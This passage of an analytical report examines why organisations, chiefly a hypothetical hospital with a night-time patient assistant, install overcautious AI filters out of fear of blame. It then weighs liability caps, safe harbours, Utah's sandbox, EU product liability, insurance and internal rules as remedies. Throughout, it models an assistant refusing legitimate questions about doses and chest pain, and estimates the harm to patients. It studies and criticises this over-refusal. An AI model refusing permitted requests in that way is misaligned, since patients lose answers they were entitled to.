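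Past cases can't show whether a patient would have called a doctor after a refusal, and patients who learned that the assistant never discusses doses may have stopped asking about them. Harmful cases are also rare, so a real test would need either far more than 1,000 messages or extra cases on risky topics. A live trial that randomly assigned patients to the narrow or broad filter would avoid some of these problems, but the hospital would first need good evidence that both filters were reasonably safe.

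### What an organisation would need to log

Most of these comparisons depend on records that ordinary incident reports don't contain:

| What to log | What it would help to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Requests that the system refused, with the filter's danger score | Whether the refusals were justified |
| Requests that users abandoned | Where people may have given up |
| Requests rerouted to a person or another model | How long users waited and whether they got an answer |
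| What users did next | Whether they rephrased, called someone, used another tool or went to hospital |
| The reason for each restriction, and who asked for it | Whether it followed an incident, a law or a guess |
| The date of each restriction's last test, with the model and filter versions | Whether the organisation is using an untested configuration |

An organisation could use its filter's danger scores in a regression discontinuity design. If the filter blocks everything that scores above 0.70, messages scoring 0.69 and 0.71 are probably similar, but only those scoring 0.69 get answers. Comparing what happened to the two groups of patients would estimate the harm or benefit of a block, at least for borderline messages.

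Other records are harder to interpret. A patient who leaves a chat may have given up or may have got what they needed, so staff would have to contact a random sample of these patients to find out. The recorded reason for a restriction could be unreliable, because an officer who expects a lawyer to read it will write "patient safety" whatever the motive was. Detailed logs could also be used as evidence against the hospital, which gives a defensive hospital a reason not to keep them.

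### Falling incident counts

If staff report only wrong answers, a fall in reported incidents doesn't show that a system has become safer, because the count can also fall when people stop using it. If an assistant causes 20 incidents in 10,000 answers one month and 12 in 4,000 the next, incidents have fallen by 40%, but the rate has risen from 2 to 3 per 1,000 answers.

An organisation may record few AI incidents because nobody notices them. Among the Prolific submissions that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 60 used AI against the instructions, and the people running the studies approved and paid for all 60, so a count of rejections would have shown no violations. A hospital could check its reporting by planting 50 known errors among the transcripts that its staff review. If staff catch only 10 of them, a month with two reported errors may have had about ten.

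## Legal and organisational remedies

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to make organisations less afraid of blame for AI, but nobody has yet shown that any of them leads organisations to restrict AI less. A US federal bill that would protect AI developers from some lawsuits has not passed. Texas and Utah have limited their regulators' powers over AI users but have not restricted legal claims by injured patients. The European Union, by contrast, will make software producers easier to sue from 9 December 2026. Organisations can also change their own approval rules without a new law.

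### How much a remedy has to change

The hospital group's night-time assistant can show how large a change might be needed. In the invented figures used earlier, the assistant harms 20 patients a year without the filter, and all 20 harms are traceable. With the filter, it harms 4 patients through wrong answers and 24 through refusals, and investigators trace a share *q* of those 24. Suppose the chief medical officer cares about patients but also counts each traceable harm as *λ* extra harms because of the blame it brings. The officer will install the filter if

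*λ*(16 − 24*q*) > 8.

The filter prevents 16 wrong-answer harms, adds 24*q* traced harms, and increases total harm by 8. A remedy can lower *λ* by making blame matter less, or raise *q* by making harm from refusals easier to trace.

| Weight on blame (*λ*) | Cut in *λ* needed if *q* stays at 10% | *q* needed if *λ* stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 33% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |
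| 10 | 94% | 63% |

If the officer is very afraid of blame, a modest version of either remedy will change nothing.

A lower *λ* can also do damage. If only 2% of refusals ended in harm, the filter would reduce total harm from 20 patients to 12. An officer who cares about patients would then install it without any threat of a lawsuit, but a manager who cares mainly about cost might not. Limiting liability is therefore more helpful and less dangerous the more conscientious the people in charge are.

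### Limits on liability

The simplest way to reduce fear of lawsuits is to limit what claimants can win or to bar their claims. Caps on damages have had no clear effect on how many tests doctors order, while complete immunity reduced testing in military hospitals. A cap may not lower *λ* enough to change what doctors do, because they still have to go through the lawsuit.

Doctors' own reports also suggest that the size of the legal risk has little effect on whether they practise defensively. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* (Katz, 2019) reports that 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest. The review cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that malpractice reform could save only 0.3% of health care spending.

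Limiting joint and several liability is a less familiar reform that may suit AI better. Under joint and several liability, a patient who wins against several defendants can collect the whole award from any one of them. A hospital that was 10% at fault for an AI error could end up paying the developer's 90% if the developer went bankrupt. Some states limit this by tying what a defendant pays to its share of the fault. Courtemanche and Garuccio find that such limits appear to improve the quality of some kinds of care, though they consider the evidence on reforms other than caps too thin for broad conclusions. The drawback is that the patient would then lose the bankrupt developer's 90%.

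The main federal proposal for AI would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, known as the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to do the following:

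- Publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations.
- Publish the model specification, including hidden instructions to the model and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing.
- Tell professionals about known limitations and ways in which the product fails.
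- Update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure.

A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose its immunity only if the delay caused the harm. Immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The bill could make AI more useful to professionals. A developer that no longer feared a lawsuit over a wrong dose would have less reason to make its model refuse doctors' questions about doses. Publishing the specification would also let hospitals see some of the restrictions on the models they buy.

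The immunity would do little for the night-time advice line, because it requires a professional who exercises independent judgement, and patients would use the line's assistant directly. A developer might respond by loosening the version it sells to doctors and leaving the public version unchanged. That would widen the gap Gringras found with the sedative question, where the model gave a psychiatrist the schedule it refused to give a patient.

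The main objection is that some injured patients would get no compensation. If a doctor reasonably relies on an AI tool and its error injures a patient, the doctor isn't negligent and the developer is immune, so neither has to pay. The bill's definition of an error includes a "material omission", so the same is true when the harm comes from an answer that left something out.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) quotes Lummis denying that the bill creates blanket immunity. Professionals would still have to check the AI's output and stand behind their advice. This answers the objection where the doctor was careless, but not where the doctor acted reasonably. It also leaves doctors as the only people a patient can easily sue, which could make them less willing to use AI. The bill might therefore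 reduce defensive behaviour by developers and increase it among their customers.

Another bill, the Right to Override Act, would protect healthcare professionals' judgement when they override an AI system's output and give them whistleblower protections, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). This could prevent a hospital from punishing a doctor who was right to distrust the software. But a doctor who follows good AI advice would get no similar protection, so the bill would not make using AI feel safer.

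Neither bill had moved beyond introduction by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe. The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. Its prospects in the next Congress look poor. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability.

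### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects only people who follow a stated standard, so in principle it can reduce fear without protecting carelessness. With such a rule, a doctor who follows a guideline advising against a routine scan could not be held negligent for not ordering the scan.

In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in a few specialties who joined a demonstration project use compliance with official guidelines as a defence against malpractice claims. Patients could not use the same guidelines to prove negligence. Few defendants ever used the defence, and the state found no measurable effect on claims or insurance premiums. The scheme may still have worked, because a doctor could order fewer scans without ever having to defend the decision in court. But if many doctors had felt safer, one might expect more of them to have used the defence.

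According to Katz, no safe harbour laws were in place by 2019 to test the idea, and nobody had measured how well guidelines protect doctors in court. Surveys suggested that doctors did not trust guidelines to protect them, and a safe harbour can't reduce defensive behaviour if the people it covers don't trust it.

Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. One such framework is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI. Discovering the violation through testing or feedback from others is also a defence.

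The protection applies only to actions by the state's attorney general, who alone can sue under the act. It doesn't give a hospital a defence against an ordinary malpractice claim. Most of the act's prohibitions also concern deliberate wrongdoing, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, so a hospital that wanted to answer patients' questions at night had little to fear from them even without the protection.

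The act does reduce the cost of an honest mistake. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue a company that fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies. Otherwise, penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. An organisation that can correct its mistakes before being sued has less reason to block everything that might be a violation. The defence also rewards organisations for looking for problems, which some farms in the food industry study had a reason to avoid.

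A safe harbour for AI could also make systems more cautious. If the standard requires a filter but doesn't require anyone to count harmful refusals, an organisation is protected only if it installs the filter. To reduce overcautious configuration, the standard would have to require tests for harm from both answers and refusals, and protect an organisation that removed a filter because of the results. The proposal for an agreed list of drug interactions would have given similar protection to doctors who used a shorter list.

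Under a safe harbour, a doctor or hospital owes patients no compensation for harm caused by following a wrong or outdated standard. This matters more for AI than for most of medicine because a standard written for one year's models may not suit the next year's.

### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product that existing rules would forbid, for a limited time and under supervision. As in a clinical trial, patients get access to something unproven while somebody collects the results. Utah has one of the most active sandboxes for AI in medicine.

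Utah's sandbox is small, with seven named participants in about two years. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists agreements with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose AI helps to diagnose dental conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* names five more. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI use AI to refill existing prescriptions, Nolla Health uses it to diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness uses it to deliver physical therapy exercises.

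The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic and the state's licensing division. At first, a doctor reviews every refill before it reaches a pharmacist. The AI can later send refills for a group of medicines directly to pharmacists, but only if it has already filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. The original agreement required 250 in total.

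This change makes the test much stronger. If 250 prescriptions produced no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If the original 250 prescriptions had been split equally across ten groups of medicines, each group would have had only 25, and the error rate in any one group could have been as high as 11%.

For treatments that AI starts itself, the office at first requires two independent doctors to approve every prescription. The company can apply to switch to weekly retrospective reviews once the AI has agreed with the doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. Later, monthly checks must cover at least 10% of cases. The restrictions can therefore loosen as evidence accumulates, which is unusual, since a hospital's filter generally has no such schedule.

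Agreement with doctors is an imperfect test, however. If doctors are right 90% of the time, the AI is right 98% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in only about 88% of cases. The AI would then fall short of 95% agreement, mainly because it is right in many cases where the doctors are wrong. This is unlikely to matter for mild acne, where doctors presumably seldom disagree, but it could keep a very accurate system under full review in a harder field.

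Utah treats an AI tool as working correctly when it refers a patient to a person, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. This protects patients from companies that might limit referrals to look efficient, but it does nothing to discourage unnecessary referrals. Companies that start treatments must report how often the AI refers patients, so the state has the figures it would need to notice the problem.

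The strongest opposition has come from doctors. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department replied the next day. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the concerns are about how the prescribing pilots are supervised, and considers such exchanges a feature of the arrangement. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals, and the office has removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list.

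Patients keep their full right to sue. The office states that its agreements "do not grant a liability shield". Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, companies can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and each company must either self-insure against the AI's clinical risks or hold a policy that explicitly covers them. This is good for injured patients, but the sandbox therefore removes a legal prohibition without reducing the fear of lawsuits. The participants also sell AI products, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a nervous hospital would act.

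One feature of the ElizaChat agreement does address that fear. According to Digital Policy Alert, the company has 30 days to fix the problem if its app strays into conversations that legally require a licensed therapist. Without this period, the company's safest option would be to make the app refuse to discuss anything close to therapy, which would exclude many of the teenagers it is meant for.

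Texas created a broader sandbox in the same law as its safe harbour. Companies can test AI in it for up to 36 months, or longer if the state finds good cause, without punishment under the rules the state has waived. The law requires an annual report on how many companies take part, but no figure appears to be public yet.

### Making the institution or the producer pay

Enterprise liability makes the hospital, rather than the individual doctor, pay for negligence. The hospital can spread the cost over many patients and is better placed to fix a faulty process. English hospitals work roughly this way, since a pooled scheme pays negligence claims against them. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of that scheme's safety standards. Obstetrics and gynaecology fell from 28% of claims in 1995–96 to 16% ten years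 later, but there was no evidence that the standards had caused the fall.

The University of Michigan's health system went further by admitting harmful errors to patients and offering compensation. Cardoso and colleagues report that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim also took less time to resolve. Michigan had introduced damage caps and other malpractice reforms in 1994, before the programme began, so these may explain part of the fall. The study measured claims and costs, not whether doctors became less defensive.

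A hospital could apply the same approach to AI by telling patients when the night-time assistant gave them a wrong answer or refused a question it should have answered. Compensating patients for both kinds of harm would give the hospital a reason to reduce both, though its lawyers would probably object to offering compensation where nobody could have brought a claim.

Enterprise liability would reduce fear among the nurses and doctors who use the assistant, but it would do less to reassure the chief medical officer who approves its use. The hospital already pays for the officer's mistakes, and the officer fears losing their reputation or job.

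The EU is placing more of the liability on producers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof too difficult. A producer can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped the Air Canada passenger who relied on the chatbot's advice about fares.

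Producers might respond by adding filters. The directive partly guards against this, because a court assessing a product meant to prevent damage must consider whether the product failed to prevent it. A patient could therefore argue that an assistant meant to identify emergencies was defective because it refused to discuss chest pain. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a producer that sells both a heavily filtered assistant and a more useful one is not automatically liable for the filtered version.

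Hospitals could also become liable, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original producer's control can be liable as its producer. Whether a hospital's own filter counts as a substantial modification would depend on how much the filter changes the assistant and its risks. This potential liability gives hospitals a reason to be careful about untested configurations, but could also deter them from removing a supplier's unnecessary restriction.

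Several American proposals would also make AI companies easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by a Democratic and a Republican senator, would hold both developers and deployers liable for harm from their systems and let people sue in federal court, according to Steptoe. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Such rules leave fewer injured people without compensation. Their effect on overcautious configuration depends on whether courts would count harm caused by an AI system's refusal. If courts didn't, the rules would strengthen the case for restrictive filters.

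### Compensation without fault

A no-fault scheme pays injured people from a fund, whether or not anyone was negligent. Because nobody has to be blamed, it could reduce defensive behaviour and compensate more people than lawsuits do.

Florida and Virginia have such schemes for babies who suffer severe neurological injuries at birth. Cardoso and colleagues summarise a review which found that the schemes kept liability insurance available to obstetricians and lowered premiums. The schemes handled only 196 cases in Florida over eight years and 30 in Virginia over nine, too few for the review to determine their effect on safety.

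A study of 571 Virginia obstetricians tested for defensive medicine more directly. Those who joined the scheme had slightly lower caesarean rates than those who didn't, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits had been causing some of the operations. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the published summary gives an estimate of 0.80% that lies outside its own confidence interval, so at least one figure must be wrong. Obstetricians also chose whether to join, so those who did may have practised differently anyway.

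A no-fault compensation fund for AI would need a way to set what each organisation pays. If every hospital paid the same fee, the hospital group would save nothing by installing the filter, but it would also save nothing by improving the assistant. If the fee depended on how many people the fund had compensated, the group would pay for 20 harms without the filter and perhaps 6 with it, since most patients harmed by refusals would never apply and so would go uncompensated. This second kind of fee would therefore restore the bias towards restriction.

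### Insurance

Insurance that pays successful claims should make a hospital less afraid of lawsuits. The exclusions for generative AI that insurers began to introduce in January 2026 have the opposite effect, at least on managers who know about them. They may also leave people injured by AI without compensation, because a small firm without cover may have no money to pay.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re and Armilla, for example, cover losses when an AI system performs worse than promised. No study appears to have measured whether the exclusions or the specialist policies change how firms configure AI.

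Insurance could reduce fear without reducing overcautious configuration. If an insurer expected one in ten harms after refusals to lead to a claim, it would predict 20 claims a year without the filter and 6.4 with it. If premiums were proportional to claims, the hospital group would pay 68% less with the filter, although 40% more patients would be harmed, and the insurer might require the filter.

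A policy that covers performance could avoid this if it counted unanswered questions as failures. Before setting a price, the insurer would then have to test how often the assistant refused legitimate requests, which would give the hospital an independent measurement of something it is unlikely to measure itself. Hospitals would have to ask for such terms, since insurers have no reason to worry about harm that never becomes a claim.

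### Duties to answer and to report refusals

Another approach is to make non-use and refusal as risky as a wrong answer. Courts could do this by treating an unreasonable failure to use AI as negligence, and some lawyers expect them to. However, patients are unlikely to sue if they don't know that a better answer existed.

In theory, larger awards could make up for the missing lawsuits. If investigators trace only one in ten harms that follow refusals, making the hospital pay ten times the damage in each traced case would, on average, make it pay for all of them. But nobody knows the true share. Suppose it is actually one in two, with awards still set at ten times the damage, and only 2% of refusals end in harm, so the filter protects patients overall. The hospital would then expect to pay for 44 harms with the filter and 20 without it, and would remove the filter.

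Requiring organisations to report harmful refusals is less drastic. It raises *q* without fixing a price. Current proposals concentrate on what AI does wrong. For example, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Steptoe lists as introduced, would give developers of models that could threaten national security or public health seven days to report activity that the Commerce Department had designated as reportable. No law appears to require organisations to report harm from refusals.

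Hospitals have some experience of reporting more than they have to. Cardoso and colleagues describe a programme in five American maternity units that combined standard guidelines, reporting and disclosure of errors, and regular audits. Over about two years, reports of unintended events rose from 43 to 84 per 1,000 births, while events with a high risk of a malpractice claim fell from 14 to 7. The programme had no comparison group, and reporting was only one part of it. Still, the example is useful for managers who worry that more reports will look like worse care.

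The practical objection is that refusals are too common for staff to investigate them all, and that most are harmless. An organisation could follow up a random sample instead, but the sample would have to be large. If the hospital group followed up 100 of its 400 refusals and found that 6 had ended in harm, the true rate of harm could be from about 2 to 13%, a range that includes the 4% at which the filter breaks even. Even following up all 400 would barely be enough to show whether the rate is above or below 4%, so hospitals with similar assistants would learn more by pooling their results.

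A law could also make refusals less harmful without counting them. The People-First Chatbot Act, another bill that Steptoe lists as introduced, would require businesses that use chatbots for customer service to transfer customers to a human agent immediately on request. This would help customers whom a chatbot had wrongly turned away, provided they realised it. It would also make chatbots more expensive to run, and some businesses might stop using them.

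### Rules inside the organisation

An organisation can reduce defensive restriction by requiring someone to sign for it. In most of the examples so far, using AI needs approval but refusing to use it does not. The hospital group could require the same signature for adding a filter or keeping the recorded message as for deploying the assistant. The officer would then be on record whichever option they chose.

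Sharing a decision among several people reduces the blame that falls on each, but the voting rule affects how many proposals they approve. If each of five committee members has a 20% chance of objecting to a proposal, and any one of them can veto it, the committee will approve only 33% of proposals. With a majority vote, it would approve 94%. These figures assume that members decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, but a committee meant to reduce fear could still block more proposals than a single nervous officer would. A veto might still make sense for proposals that could kill someone.

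Each restriction should have a written reason and an expiry date. Utah's agreements with AI companies expire after 12 months, though the state can extend them twice. A hospital's restrictions can stay in place long after the model that made them necessary is no longer in use. For a filter on questions about doses, the hospital could record which error led to it, who approved it, and what test result would justify removing it.

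If restrictions have expiry dates, a busy hospital might let an important safeguard lapse. The date should therefore trigger a review, and the restriction should stay in place until somebody completes it. For minor restrictions, such as a ban on using AI to draft internal emails, it would be safer to let them end unless somebody renews them.

The review should include a new test on past requests whenever the model, the filter or the patients have changed. Better models can make a filter unnecessary, but they can also make it more important, for example if patients start asking the assistant about more serious problems.

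Staff also need an approved tool that is good enough to use. A ban, or an approved assistant that refuses much of what they ask, may push some of them towards shadow AI. An employer could check whether the tool is good enough by asking staff which tasks they can't do with it, as long as they can answer without getting into trouble. The German survey of managers found more defensive decisions in teams that looked for someone to blame, so a well-designed form is unlikely to help much in an organisation that punishes every error.

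None of these rules takes away a patient's right to compensation, but they create documents that a patient's lawyer could use. A hospital's lawyers may therefore advise against recording that a filter was removed, or why. But the hospital would also lose some protection by following that advice, because a record of what it tested and why it chose that configuration is probably its best evidence that it took reasonable care if the assistant later harms someone.
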